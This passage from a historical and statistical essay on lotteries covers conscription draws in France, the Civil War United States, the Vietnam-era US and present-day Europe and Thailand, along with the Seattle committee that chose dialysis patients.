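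After the draw, a medical board chaired by the prefect, the head of the department, examined the men and heard their claims to exemption. It excused men who were too short or infirm, and some on whom a family depended, such as the eldest of a group of orphans. The numbers therefore set the order in which men were called, and a man with a middling number could still be called up. An English magazine article of about 1854, reprinted by Dickens Journals Online, describes "tremor and anxiety up to one hundred and fifty" in a district that owed 100 men. It also reports that doctors rejected 36 percent of the men outside the great cities, and that some men cut off a finger or pulled out their teeth to fail the examination. Because the examination came after the draw, such injuries could still keep a man out of the army, although Elster thought a lottery would discourage them.

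A man who drew a bad number and passed the examination could still hire a substitute. The substitute had to be fit, owe no service himself, and be under 30, or under 35 if he was a former soldier. The two men signed a civil contract, and if the substitute deserted within a year, the man who had hired him had to serve instead. A conscript who did not hire a substitute served six years, or seven under a law of 1832.

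### Three families and a price of 1,800 francs

The Spectator's 1863 article *Conscription in France* put the earlier price of a privately hired substitute at 1,200 to 1,800 francs, or 2,000 at most, depending on the chance of war. According to Dickens Journals Online, prices rose to 4,000 or 5,000 francs as the danger grew.

Suppose a canton has 100 fit young men and must supply 30 soldiers. A substitute costs 1,800 francs. A rich family waits for the draw and pays for a substitute only if its son is drafted. A second family joins a fund before the draw and pays 540 francs, which is 30 percent of the price of a substitute, because its son has a 30 percent chance of being drafted. A poor family lives on 600 francs a year and can afford neither.

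| Family | Pays before the draw | Good number (70 percent) | Bad number (30 percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | Nothing | Son stays at home | Pays 1,800 francs, son stays at home |
| Insured | 540 francs | Son stays at home | Fund pays, son stays at home |
| Poor | Nothing | Son stays at home | Son serves for years |

The rich family and the insured family both lose 540 francs on average, but the insured family pays a fixed amount instead of gambling. The lottery affects only these two families' money, while for the poor family it determines whether their son must serve until he is nearly thirty. The army gets 30 men in any case, but some of them are now poor men who drew good numbers and serve as substitutes because they needed the money.

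If all 100 families joined the fund, they would collect 54,000 francs, exactly enough for 30 substitutes. Real clubs in the countryside were much smaller, with seven or eight fathers pooling their money and dividing it among those whose sons drew bad numbers. Eight families paying 540 francs each would have 4,320 francs, enough for two substitutes, but three or more of their sons would draw bad numbers about 45 percent of the time. If exactly three did, each of their families would receive 1,440 francs and have to find another 360. Insurance companies in the cities could spread the risk over more people, but the public thought it unsafe to deal with them and was often right. In Brittany, sorcerers sold incantations that supposedly never failed to bring a good number, though in this canton seven in ten men would have drawn one anyway.

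Medical rejections raise the cost for healthy men. If the board turns away 36 of the 100, it must take 30 of the other 64, so a healthy man has a 47 percent chance of having to serve and should expect to pay about 840 francs for insurance. A fund that charged everyone 540 francs would appeal most to the families of healthy sons and soon run short of money.

The politician Adolphe Thiers defended substitution in the French assembly in 1848. According to The Spectator's report of his speech, he argued that equal service is not equal hardship, because a farmhand loses less by a few years in the army than a man who has just begun a profession. A draw cannot take account of this difference, while paying a willing substitute moves the burden to someone who minds it less. But what a man will pay depends on his wealth as well as on how much he dreads the army, so a peasant desperate to stay on his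 farm could not outbid a rich idler. Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, Napoleon's nephew, writing from prison in 1843, called the trade a "traite des blancs", a white slave trade that protected the sons of the middle class.

### How France closed the exits

Welman thinks the French were resigned to the system more than they supported it. In the first years, people in Brittany and the Aveyron went into mourning for conscripts, and in Loire-Inférieure they beat the gendarmes who came for men in hiding. Resistance then declined, even though the army was taking one in three of each year's men by the early 1850s, up from one in six or seven. Welman attributes this partly to prefects who made an effort to treat conscripts well, and partly to falling prices, which allowed some peasants and workers to afford substitutes. Many families saved for years. Others paid to keep up appearances, since a grocer might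 stop giving credit to parents who could not buy out their son.

After becoming Emperor Napoleon III, Louis-Napoleon replaced the private trade in substitutes with a state monopoly. Under a law of April 1855, a man could pay a fee to an army fund instead of serving, and the fund paid bonuses to soldiers who re-enlisted. This was a form of commutation, a fixed payment to the state for release from service, though the fee was supposed to pay for a replacement. The Spectator's *The New French Prætorian Army* gives the fee as £112, about 2,800 francs, compared with £123 to £136 from the private companies. In 1855, 22,427 men paid it, or 16 percent of that year's conscripts. In *Filling the ranks*, Rouanet and Piano (2020) argue that the state regulated the market when the army was expanding because rising prices encouraged fraud and brought in worse soldiers.

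The Spectator suspected favouritism, because about a third of conscripts had bought their way out in republican Lot-et-Garonne but only 2 percent had done so in Corsica, which was loyal to the emperor. Wealth is a simpler explanation, since several departments with high buyout rates were in the prosperous area around Paris, while many with low rates were poor and remote.

The new fee was unpopular because it had to be paid in full within ten days of the medical board's closing, whereas private companies had accepted instalments. The war minister also set the amount, and in 1867 he raised it from £84 to £120, about 3,000 francs. The Spectator expected the increase to lead to the conscription of at least 10,000 extra men whose parents had been saving for the old price. Early official reports showed more soldiers re-enlisting than men buying exemption, but according to Welman the supply of experienced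 soldiers fell short overall, so the army became smaller as well as older.

In 1867, French people petitioned against Napoleon III's proposal for universal military service. They disliked the draw but preferred it to universal service because it spared most families. A compromise law of February 1868 brought back private substitution. Two years later, Prussia and its German allies defeated France. A parliamentary commission blamed the defeat partly on the army's small size, according to the Centre de doctrine d'emploi des forces' *Lettre de la Prospective n°2* (2017).

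The law of 27 July 1872 ended substitution but kept the lottery, which now decided how long a man served. Loua's *L'armée française au point de vue économique et statistique* reports that in 1876 about 96,000 men owed five years, 40,497 owed a year or six months, and another 9,615 served a single year as "volunteers". The volunteers, mostly young men heading for business or the professions, had to pass an examination or present a diploma and pay 1,500 francs for their keep, so money still bought a shorter term. A law of 1889 cut full service to three years. On 21 March 1905 France abolished the lottery, which was no longer needed because all fit men now owed the same two years.

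### The three-hundred-dollar fee

The Enrollment Act of 3 March 1863 began the draft in the Northern states, known as the Union. According to Prologue Magazine, officials placed men aged 20 to 35 and unmarried men up to 45 in the first class, and everyone else liable to serve in the second. Each district had a quota, and its volunteers counted towards it. If too few men volunteered, a blindfolded citizen drew names in public from sealed envelopes in a large trunk, as EBSCO's *First National Draft Law* describes. The draft's main purpose was to frighten districts into finding more volunteers, which many did by offering cash bounties.

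A drafted man who passed the examination could send a substitute or pay a fee for release, called commutation. The law let the secretary of war set the fee at up to $300, and he chose the maximum. *Series III Volume V- Serial 126*, part of the Union's published war records, explains that a man paying the fee gave the money to his local tax collector and exchanged the receipt for a certificate of exemption. An unskilled labourer earned about a dollar a day, so the fee was roughly a year's wages. Supporters thought the fee would help poorer men by keeping down the price of substitutes, since nobody would pay a substitute much more than the government charged.

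A Frenchman who hired a substitute still supplied the army with a soldier, but an American who paid the $300 commutation fee supplied only money, so officials had to draw another name or pay a bounty to recruit someone else.

### New York, July 1863

New York City held its first drawing on Saturday 11 July. The next day the head of the draft, James Fry, told his officer there to keep the proceedings entirely public and to give newspapers the names if they wanted them. On Monday a crowd stormed the draft office on Third Avenue and burned it. For four days rioters fought the police, looted houses and attacked prominent supporters of the war. They also hunted Black residents, killing at least eleven Black men, several by hanging, and burned down the Colored Orphan Asylum, from which more than 200 children escaped. Over a hundred people died before soldiers, some of them straight from the battle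 of Gettysburg, restored order.

On banners, rioters complained of "rich man's money and poor man's blood". A draw that nobody could buy out of would have answered that complaint. But many rioters objected to being conscripted at all, or to fighting a war that since January had also been a war to end slavery, and such a draw would have made their position worse. Neither complaint explains the attacks on Black New Yorkers. Many of the rioters were Irish labourers who competed with Black workers for jobs and had heard politicians warn that freed slaves would come north and take more of those jobs.

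The city's response suggests that fear of having to serve mattered more than resentment of those who could pay to avoid it. The county's supervisors set aside $2 million, largely to hire substitutes for poor men with families, which gave them the same way out as the rich. Drawing resumed on 19 August without trouble, but about 10,000 soldiers were in the city by then, so the money alone does not explain the calm.

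### Who paid and who served

In the first draft, officials drew 292,441 names. Of these men, 39,417 never reported and examiners exempted 164,394. Another 88,170 had to serve, pay or find a substitute. Only 9,880 of them served, about 3% of all the men drawn.

The four drafts drew about 777,000 names. Some 161,000 of these men failed to report. Officials released another 93,000, mostly because quotas were already full, and examiners exempted 316,000. The remaining 207,000 divided as follows.

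| Drafts | Served in person | Sent a substitute | Paid the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1863 and spring 1864 | 13,000 | 35,000 | 85,000 |
| The last two, after July 1864 | 33,000 | 39,000 | 2,000 |
| All four | 46,000 | 74,000 | 87,000 |

Men who were not rich also paid the $300 fee. A study on the website of the Mahoning Valley Civil War Round Table (2018) finds that almost 25 percent of merchants paid it and another 12 percent sent substitutes, while 33 percent of farmers paid it. The study concludes that farmers and labourers could generally afford the fee but not a substitute. Eugene Murdock reached the same conclusion by comparing New York districts by wealth per head. James Geary, in his history of the Union draft, *We Need Men* (1991), also rejected the idea that conscription fell mainly on the poor.

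These comparisons show who escaped service, but not how hard it was for them to pay. A labourer who borrowed a year's wages counts the same as a merchant who hardly noticed the expense. The comparisons also don't show whose money it was. Towns and counties paid for many poorer men, and others joined draft clubs like the French ones. If a club expected one member in ten to need the fee, each could put in $30. The charge that the rich bought their way out while the poor fought is therefore too simple for 1863, though it would have been closer to the truth if communities had not spent so much on poorer men. Drafted men were also a small part of an army of about two million. Most soldiers had volunteered, and the bounties paid to later volunteers were worth most to men with little money.

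### Why Congress stopped selling exemptions

Commutation was failing as a way to raise an army. In a letter in *Series III Volume III- Serial 124*, an official used the results of the first draft to estimate what would happen if the Union drafted all 3 million men still available. Examiners would hold about 1 million to service. Of these, four-sevenths would pay the commutation fee, two-sevenths would send substitutes and one-seventh would serve. The Union would thus get only about 143,000 drafted men and 286,000 substitutes from the whole country.

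In February 1864 Congress changed the law so that paying the commutation fee exempted a man from only one draft, and for at most a year. In July it abolished commutation for everyone except men with religious objections to fighting. The share of men held to service who served in person rose from about 10 percent in the first two drafts to 45 percent in the last two.

Substitution remained legal, but without the $300 fee as an alternative, the price of a substitute rose, in some places to $1,000 or more. Ending the fee, which critics had called blood money, met the army's need for men. But farmers and labourers lost a way to avoid service that they had been able to afford, and hiring a substitute mostly suited the rich.

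## The 1969 United States draft lottery and the conscription lotteries of today

The United States still chose men by lot when it drafted them for the First World War, but it no longer let them buy their way out. *Randomization and Social Affairs* (Fienberg, 1971) describes how officials assigned the numbers several days before the draw so that nobody could accuse them of saving good ones for friends. On 20 July 1917 they began drawing 10,500 black capsules from a large glass bowl, stirring the rest at intervals. Newton Baker, the secretary of war, said they had tried to preserve fairness and also "all those appearances of fairness which are necessary to satisfy the country".

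The 1940 draw used the same bowl and went badly. Each local draft board shuffled its men's cards and numbered them. In Washington, officials put the numbers 1 to 9,000 into capsules and poured them into the bowl about a hundred at a time, in roughly consecutive order. They stirred the capsules with a paddle made from a rafter of Independence Hall, but witnesses thought the paddle was too small to reach deep enough. Two University of Chicago scholars, Walter Bartky and Samuel Stouffer, noticed that no number between 300 and 600 had come up in the first 2,400 draws. The chance of that gap in a fair draw is less than 1 in 10^41.

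The poor mixing probably did little harm, because the boards had shuffled the cards before numbering them. The men who held number 450, which turned out to be a good one, had received it by chance.

### Local boards and a ban from Congress

By the 1960s the government had stopped drawing lots. It gave quotas to thousands of local boards, staffed by volunteers, which called the oldest eligible men first. The boards had wide discretion to grant temporary deferments, and critics accused some boards of favouritism. Johnson, Dawes and Conley (2019), in *How Does a Statistician Raise an Army*, cite research showing that the draft took poor men, Black men and high school graduates at higher rates than others. It also fell more heavily on cities and on some regions, such as the Northeast.

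President Johnson proposed a lottery in March 1967, and Congress responded by forbidding him to hold one without its approval. According to Fienberg, opponents worried that fewer men would enlist or train as officers, but did not mind the randomness. The worry was reasonable, since many men volunteered only because they expected to be drafted anyway, and a man with a high lottery number would no longer have that reason.

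President Nixon persuaded Congress to lift the ban in 1969. His order of 26 November set up a national order of call based on birthdays, under which a man would face the main risk for one year instead of several. But boards still decided who was available, and the lottery replaced only the choice among those men. Marquette University Law School's *Remembering Conscription in the United States* (2011) notes that students kept their deferments.

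### 366 capsules

Two officers, Captain William Pascoe and Colonel Charles Fox, prepared the draw over the weekend before 1 December. They put slips with the January dates into 31 capsules, placed the capsules in a wooden box and pushed them to one side with a cardboard divider. They poured the 29 capsules for February into the empty part and used the divider to push them in with the January capsules. They did the same with each later month, so the January capsules were mixed eleven times and the December capsules once.

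Fox shook the box several times and carried it up three flights of stairs, which Pascoe thought mixed the capsules further. On the day of the draw, officials poured the capsules into a bowl two feet deep, and nobody stirred them. A congressman drew the first one on live television and about fifty other people drew the rest, mostly from the top. The first date drawn was 14 September, so every eligible man born on that day received number 1. The last was 8 June, which received number 366.

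A second draw ranked the letters of the alphabet, to decide between men with the same birthday. It also looks uneven, because only three of the first thirteen letters drawn came from the first half of the alphabet. A fair draw would produce an imbalance this large, in either direction, about once in 60 times.

In 1970 officials began by calling men with numbers up to 30 and raised the limit by 30 a month. The highest number they reached was 195, according to The Harvard Crimson's *national draft quota set at 17000* (1970). The table gives the average number for each birth month, which Fienberg calculated, and how many dates in that month had numbers of 195 or lower, based on the Selective Service System's official list, *1970 Vietnam Lottery* (2020).

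| Month | Average number | Dates at or below 195 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 201.2 | 14 of 31 |
| February | 203.0 | 13 of 29 |
| March | 225.8 | 10 of 31 |
| April | 203.7 | 12 of 30 |
| May | 208.0 | 14 of 31 |
| June | 195.7 | 14 of 30 |
| July | 181.5 | 18 of 31 |
| August | 173.5 | 19 of 31 |
| September | 157.3 | 19 of 30 |
| October | 182.5 | 14 of 31 |
| November | 148.7 | 22 of 30 |
| December | 121.5 | 26 of 31 |

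In a fair draw, each month's lottery numbers would average about 183.5, and a 31-day month would have 16 or 17 dates with numbers at or below 195. The first six months all averaged above 183.5, and the last six all averaged below it. The army could call men born on 84 percent of December's dates but only 45 percent of January's.

Not everyone with a lottery number of 195 or lower had to serve. A draft counsellor told The Harvard Crimson that many draft boards had too few available men under the limit to fill their quotas, because the Defense Department had not understood how a lottery would work. It had already advertised the limits and could not easily raise them.

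### Testing for bad luck

To judge whether December was merely unlucky, one needs to know how much a month's average varies in a fair draw. For a month of 31 days, the standard error, or typical distance from 183.5, is

√((366² − 1)/12) × √(1/31) × √(335/365) ≈ 18.2.

The first factor is the spread of the numbers from 1 to 366, the second adjusts for averaging over 31 days, and the third adjusts for drawing each number only once. December's average is 62 below the expected 183.5, or about 3.4 standard errors. In a fair lottery, a given month would average that low about once in 3,000 draws.

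This exaggerates the evidence, because people singled out December only after seeing that its average was the most extreme of the twelve. Any month's average could have been too high or too low, so there were 24 ways to find something this odd. The chance of finding at least one in a fair draw is therefore up to 24 times higher, or about 1 in 130.

Using the whole year is better. *Nonrandom Risk* (Starr, 1997) divides both the dates and the numbers in half. The first 183 days of the year should have received about half of the numbers from 1 to 183, but they received only 74, and the last 183 days received 109. Fewer than one in 2,000 fair draws would be this uneven. Starr also calculates the correlation between a date's place in the year and its number, which needs no grouping. The correlation is −0.226, so a birthday 100 days later tended to get a number about 23 lower. Only about one in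 60,000 fair draws would give a correlation that strong in either direction.

The officers had filled the box in calendar order, which was a good reason to look for a trend across the year whatever the numbers were. This answers the possible objection that statisticians also chose these tests after seeing the numbers.

### Too late to draw again

By 16 December, four students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had compared the monthly averages and told The Harvard Crimson (1969) that officials had forgotten to mix the capsules. Johnson and colleagues show that the White House also knew of the problem. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, learned from a memo of 13 December that the late months, "which had been put into the jar last", had been drawn first. He passed this on to Nixon, and on 29 December an aide wrote that it had disturbed the president. Within a few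 days, a White House official told a reporter that such talk was "purely speculative" and that there was no possibility of another drawing (Rosenbaum, 1970, *Statisticians charge draft lottery was not random*).

There was a case for keeping the result. Hundreds of thousands of men already had numbers, and the first were about to enter the army. A second draw would have put men who had been told they were safe at risk of being drafted, and they could have complained, with some justification, that the government was repeating the lottery until it got the result it wanted.

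Thirteen plaintiffs asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop call-ups under the lottery. One of them, a graduate student named David Stodolsky, had run the statistics himself. He had drawn number 47 but said this had nothing to do with the suit. Judge James Doyle refused to issue a restraining order. He also refused to dismiss the case, because he saw a discrepancy between the random selection the president had ordered and the actual result, according to The Daily Nebraskan's *Court suit planned against draft lottery* (1970).

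Two men in California later appealed a judgment that the draw had been fair enough. The Ninth Circuit ruled against them in *United States v. Kotrlik* (1972), agreeing with the trial court that the draw was random in the ordinary English sense because it followed no plan and nobody had deliberately picked the defendants' birthdays.

The judges were right that nobody controlled the outcome, which is enough to make the draw a lottery. But it was accidentally weighted, like the Atlantic City jury list that gave some people two chances. The government's best defence was that nobody could have known beforehand which birthdays were likely to be drawn early. Pascoe couldn't say which end of the box he had poured from, so the late months might have ended up at the bottom of the bowl instead of the top. Before the draw, a man born in December therefore had no reason to expect worse luck than anyone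 else. The defence would not hold for a second draw by the same method, because after 1969 anybody could have guessed the effect.

### Two coins are better than one

Senator Edward Kennedy wrote to the National Academy of Sciences 17 days after the draw to ask whether it had been random and how to run a better one. The academy's president passed the questions to John Tukey of Princeton, one of the country's leading statisticians, who recruited five colleagues and drafted testimony for a Senate hearing. Johnson and colleagues found the testimony among Tukey's papers, but no sign that he delivered it.

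Randomness lies in what we know about the process and how likely that process makes each outcome. It "does not lie in the appearance of a single result," Tukey wrote. A fair draw is as likely to put the 366 dates in calendar order as in any other particular order, so no result can prove by itself that a draw was unfair, and an even-looking result cannot prove that it was fair. You can learn almost nothing about a coin from one toss. To judge it, you would need to examine it or toss it many times. A draft lottery happens once a year, so Tukey thought officials should choose a process that would stay fair even if part of it failed.

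Tukey's example uses two coins. Two people who don't trust each other can each toss one and let the result depend on whether the coins match. If the first coin lands heads with probability p and the second is fair, the chance of a match is

p × ½ + (1 − p) × ½ = ½,

whatever p is. One of them can even bring a coin with two heads without gaining anything. If both coins are biased and land heads 60 percent of the time, the chance of a match is 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 percent, so an error of ten percentage points shrinks to two.

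Tukey proposed two independent random pairings for the draft. The first would match each date with an arbitrary number from 501 to 866, and the second would match those numbers with places 1 to 366 in the order of call. If 16 June was paired with 864, and 864 with 137, men born on 16 June would be 137th in the order of call. Officials could hold the two draws at the same time in cities far apart. If either draw was truly random, the final order would be random, even if the other draw had gone badly. The draft boards of 1940 had achieved something similar by shuffling their cards before the clumsy draw in Washington.

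The two pairings have to be independent, because an official who controlled both, or two officials working together, could still arrange the result.

### The draw of July 1970

Curtis Tarr, the new head of the draft, consulted Tukey and used a simpler version of the plan. Rosenblatt and Filliben (1971), in *Randomization and the Draft Lottery*, describe the procedure, which their laboratory, the National Bureau of Standards, had helped to prepare:

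1. Statisticians took 78 random orderings of the numbers 1 to 365 from published tables. Their advisers threw three dice to determine which of these would supply 25 random calendars and 25 random lists of numbers.
2. The statisticians sealed all 50 in unmarked envelopes and shuffled each set.
3. On 29 June a witness picked one calendar, and officials put the dates into capsules in that order. They loaded the numbers into other capsules in the order of a list from a second envelope.
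4. A third envelope fixed the order in which the capsules went into two transparent drums, one for dates and one for numbers.
5. On 1 July officials turned the drums and then drew a date from one and a number from the other. The first pair was 16 September and 139.

The drum of dates turned for an hour beforehand. The other drum malfunctioned and turned for only half an hour, but this hardly mattered because the numbers had gone in at random. The statistician David Moore said of the method, "It's awful, but it's random." Rosenblatt and Filliben found no significant correlation between the order in which capsules went in and the order in which they came out. Starr repeated the half-year test on the new numbers and found an imbalance that chance would produce about half the time.

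The idea of loading the capsules in random order may have come from Jonathan Still, a student at the University of Chicago. In May 1970 he wrote to the draft's headquarters to suggest filling the bowl in an order taken from a table of random numbers and then drawing in public as before. A colonel sent him a form reply. Still's professor forwarded the letter to Tukey, who kept it.

Tukey trusted tables more than bowls but knew the public would want to see a bowl. Using both a table and drums also keeps the draw fair if the drums mix badly or if a dishonest official knows what order the table gave.

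### What better mixing could not fix

Noah Frank writes in a student essay that Nixon wanted the lottery to calm the campuses, partly because men with high numbers would feel less threatened. In *Caught in the Draft* (2011), Erikson and Stoker studied how draft numbers affected men's politics. They used interviews from before the draw and from 1973 with men who had left high school in 1965. Men with low numbers became more opposed to the war, more liberal and more likely to vote Democratic than men with high numbers. They were also more likely to have abandoned the party they had supported as teenagers. Military service did not explain the difference, so the threat of the draft seems to have been enough to cause it.

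The sample was small, about 260 people, and the effects appeared only among those who had been preparing for college. That makes sense, because deferments had protected many of these men until about the time of the draw. The comparison also cannot show whether low numbers turned men against the war, high numbers made men care less about it, as Nixon had hoped, or both.

Washington Monthly called the shift towards the Democrats permanent because interviews in the 1990s showed traces of it. But in *Are There Long-Term Effects of the Vietnam Draft on Political Attitudes* (2018), Green, Davenport and Hanson surveyed men between 2014 and 2016 who had been in the lotteries of 1969 to 1971, and found no appreciable effect on a wide range of attitudes. Voter records showed no difference in turnout or party registration. Either the effects faded or the earlier small sample had exaggerated them.

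The 1970 changes to the draw gave the men in the pool equal chances, and few people seem to have disputed the later draws, but the changes did not affect who was in the pool. A student deferment was meant only to postpone the risk, yet a man who entered college in 1969 and kept his deferment for four years came out after the draft had ended. Congress stopped granting deferments to new students in 1971, which addressed that complaint better than any change to the draw could. A fairer draw also did not address the objection of men who thought that nobody should be fighting in Vietnam, because in their view it only spread a wrong more evenly.

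### Volunteers first

Countries that still draw lots for soldiers usually take volunteers first, which reduces the number they have to draft. Suppose a district has 100 eligible men and needs 30. If nobody volunteers, each man has a 30 percent chance of being drafted. If 20 volunteer, the district drafts only ten of the other 80, so each of them has a 12.5 percent chance.

Thailand holds the most public of these draws. Every April, men of about 21 reach into a box and pull out a red card, which means they must serve, or a black one, which means they are released. If enough men in a district volunteer, nobody there has to draw. Volunteers also serve for less time. A university graduate has typically served six months if he volunteered and a year if he drew red, so he can expect less service by volunteering if he thinks his chance of drawing red is above one half. Fear of the draw thus leads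 men to volunteer, much as fear of the Union's draft did.

In Lithuania, which restored conscription in 2015, a computer puts eligible young men into a random order each year, and the army calls them up in that order to fill the places that volunteers don't fill. In Denmark 18-year-olds draw numbers, and those with low numbers are conscripted only when volunteers run short. Danish women used to serve only if they wished, but those who turn 18 after 1 July 2025 are in the draw on the same terms as men, which roughly doubles the pool and halves each man's risk of being conscripted. Denmark also decided to lengthen basic service from four months to eleven.

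In October 2025 negotiators from Germany's governing parties proposed a lottery to select young men for medical examination and possible service. The defence minister, Boris Pistorius, objected because he wanted all young men to be examined. The law that parliament passed that December relies on volunteers. It requires men born in 2008 or later to fill in a questionnaire and provides for medical examinations. If too few men volunteer, parliament can vote for compulsory service, and eligible men may then be chosen by lottery.

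The United States has not drafted anyone since 1973. Men still have to register, and a law enacted in December 2025 gave the government a year to start registering them automatically from its own records. This would add men who never signed up to the pool. Congress would have to pass another law before anyone could be drafted, and a lottery would then decide the order in which men were called, starting with those who turn 20 that year.

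### Latvia, 2 December 2026

Latvia, which borders Russia, brought back compulsory service in 2023. On 2 December 2026 its defence ministry used a random-number program to select 1,400 men for eleven months of service from July 2027, up from 400 a year earlier, according to Daily Baltic's *Latvia to randomly select 1,400 citizens for 2027 military service* (2026). Under the rules in the Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Valsts aizsardzības dienesta 2027. gada jūlija iesaukumam obligātā kārtā atlasīs 1400 Latvijas*, the pool contained men born between 1 January 2004 and 2 December 2008 who lived in Latvia, including university students but not those still at school. By 23 November, 1,225 people had volunteered for the same intake, 58 of them for five years in the National Guard. Applications reopened two days after the draw.

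Not all of the 1,400 will serve. Doctors still have to examine them, because the examination comes after the draw, as it did in nineteenth-century France. A man can also ask to postpone service up to the age of 24 for an important reason, such as a university scholarship, a place in a national sports team or the care of a child. He can challenge the decision before a commission and then in court.

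The ministry streamed the draw on Facebook and YouTube, and a commission of its own officials supervised it. The stream identified the men only by number, and each could log in to a website to see whether the program had selected him. Tukey's warning applies here. A viewer in 1969 could see that nobody stirred the bowl, but someone watching a program produce numbers on a screen cannot tell whether it works properly. Latvia could reduce the need for trust by combining the program's output with a number that someone outside the ministry draws in public.

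LA.LV's *Pēc vakardienas Valsts aizsardzības dienesta “loterijas” vecāku domas dalās* (2026) reported that parents argued about the draw on Facebook, some of them alarmed and others pointing to the benefits of service. The same outlet put the summer 2026 intake at 1,277. Most of these must have been volunteers, because the ministry had called up only 400 men by lot, and about a third of those men never came for their medical examination, according to nra.lv's *Katrs trešais obligātā kārtā VAD iesauktais pavēsti ignorē* (2026). Some may not have seen the summons, which goes to an official electronic mailbox if a man has one, but the law still holds them responsible. If a third of the new group of 1,400 also stay away, about 470 men will be missing.

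## Committees and lotteries for scarce dialysis and drugs

Unlike military service, a scarce medical treatment is usually something people want, and a dose or a machine often cannot be divided without becoming useless. In the most famous case, a Seattle committee in the early 1960s considered drawing lots but instead chose which patients would receive life-saving dialysis.

Until 1960 permanent kidney failure was always fatal. Dialysis machines could clean a patient's blood, but each connection destroyed an artery and a vein, so doctors could treat a patient only a few times. Belding Scribner, a doctor at the University of Washington, then designed a plastic tube that stayed in the patient's arm and let nurses reconnect the machine indefinitely. A dialysis centre opened in Seattle in January 1962 with three machines, enough for about nine patients, according to Sanford's *What Scribner Wrought*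 (2010). University of Washington Magazine's *A stroke of genius saved countless lives with dialysis* puts the capacity at 12 patients and the number in need at 60.

### Seven citizens in Seattle

According to the journalist Shana Alexander's report in Life magazine (1962), doctors first ruled out patients who were medically or psychiatrically unsuitable, and advised rejecting children and anyone over 45. The county medical society then appointed seven unpaid members to choose among the rest: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. The doctors gave them no guidelines. The members decided to stay anonymous and not to learn the patients' names. They accepted only residents of Washington state, whose taxes had helped to pay for the research, and listed factors to consider, including age, sex, dependants, income, education, occupation and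 emotional stability.

Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. The committee had two places for five candidates, all of whom would die without treatment. A housewife from Walla Walla could not commute to Seattle, and her husband had no money to move the family. A chemist and an accountant had the best education. A small businessman had three children and was active in his church, which the surgeon took as a sign of moral strength. An aircraft worker had six children, and the labour leader argued that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than one with six. After an hour and a half, the committee chose the aircraft worker and the businessman.

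At their first meeting the committee members had seriously discussed drawing straws, and the surgeon said he was almost ready to vote for it. With two places for five people, a draw would have given each a 40 percent chance. The minister often wondered what he would say if he met a man he had voted against, and decided he would explain his reasons. Elster's disappointed loser wants such reasons, but because the committee was anonymous, the rejected patients had nobody to ask for them.

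Alexander saw how arbitrary the committee's reasons were, and ironically advised future candidates to father many children, throw away their money and fall ill when few others were dying of the same disease.

In 1967 the psychiatrist David Sanders and the law professor Jesse Dukeminier attacked the committee for measuring people by a "middle-class suburban value system". They wrote that the Pacific Northwest was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". As Sanford explains, they accepted that doctors might need wide discretion while dialysis was experimental, but thought an established treatment required an open and fair procedure. They compared the patients to people in an overcrowded lifeboat. American judges and commentators had suggested that lots might be a fair way to decide whom to sacrifice, while English courts held that everyone should die or be rescued together. Sanders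 and Dukeminier didn't know which method was best for dialysis, but they preferred any of the alternatives they considered to judging each patient's social worth.

Some medical specialists outside Seattle shared the committee's values. The *Harveian Oration 2025* (2025), a lecture on the history of kidney medicine, reports that a pioneer of dialysis at the Royal Free Hospital in London thought the best patients had a stable marriage, their own home, private transport and enough income. Seattle attracted more criticism partly because its committee had let a journalist describe how it chose patients.

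### Chance, usefulness and responsibility

Philosophers and theologians soon took up the case. James Childress argued in 1970 that doctors should decide who was medically suitable and that chance should then choose among them. He thought this respected patients' equality and protected their trust in their doctors, since they would not have to worry about seeming worthy. A lottery would also spare rejected patients the knowledge that others thought their lives less valuable. Paul Ramsey took a similar view that year. In a passage that Sefaria reprints, he wrote that when not all lives can be saved, "men should stand aside as far as possible from the choice". Ramsey allowed exceptions when a group shared an urgent purpose, as when a lifeboat needs people who can row.

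Nicholas Rescher had proposed combining scores with a lottery in 1969. He would have scored patients on their medical prospects, life expectancy, family responsibilities, and past and future services to society. The scores would produce a shortlist somewhat longer than the number of places, and a lottery would choose from it unless the remaining differences between patients were very large. In Seattle, the committee might have kept the best three of the five candidates and drawn two by lot. Rescher thought that no scoring system was accurate enough to justify fine distinctions, and that patients could accept bad luck more easily than a low score. Thoreau, though, might have scored too low to enter the lottery.

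Others saw drawing lots as avoiding a duty. Rabbi Walter Wurzburger, whom Sefaria quotes alongside Ramsey, wanted a rational system of priorities and wrote that "we cannot abdicate this responsibility", however painful it is to play God. He was right that a lottery is itself a choice, and that someone must answer for it when it passes over the patient who would have gained most. But this counts against lotteries only when someone can identify that patient. Taking responsibility did not make the Seattle members' guesses about widows' marriage prospects more accurate.

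Childress's proposal also relies on the medical screening being purely medical. According to Alexander, only about one in 50 people dying of kidney disease qualified as a candidate, and doctors considered emotional maturity as well as physical strength. A doctor who believed that married men with steady jobs coped best could have excluded others before any draw. Every scrutiny has this weakness. A lottery at the end would have replaced the most visible judgments in Seattle, but doctors would still have made these earlier ones.

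Later guidance in the United States mostly moved away from judging patients by their social worth. Sanford reports that a federal advisory group drafted rules in 2009 for sharing ventilators in a pandemic. According to Sanford, the group cited the outcry over Seattle and rejected any comparison of people's overall worth to society, but was more open to giving priority to health workers who could save others, if there was good evidence that this would work.

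### Congress pays for the kidneys

The Seattle centre chose patients partly by their ability to pay. Treatment cost $15,000 a year, and by 1965 the centre expected patients to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years. The town of Shelton held pancake breakfasts and bake sales to raise $30,000 for a young milkman, who got a place.

On 30 October 1972 President Nixon signed a law that extended Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, to most people with permanent kidney failure, whatever their age. With reliable funding, hospitals and companies could buy more machines, so few patients had to compete for them. Seattle's centre had already become able to treat more people and had stopped selecting patients. One account dates this change to 1967, when home dialysis freed places at the centre, and another to 1971, when state funds, insurance and donations covered everyone suitable.

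The number of patients in the federal programme rose from about 16,000 in 1974 to 437,000 in 2007, and its annual cost rose from $229 million to $23.9 billion. The cost per patient fell slightly in 1974 dollars, from about $14,300 to $13,000, so the real growth in spending came from treating more people. Savage and Browne complain in *Dialysis rationing and the just allocation of resources* that the government solved the problem of access but avoided the question of how to ration fairly. They are right, but expanding access was a good way to avoid it. Money could not end the rationing of kidney transplants, which still depend on the supply of organs.

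### A shortage that helped to test a drug

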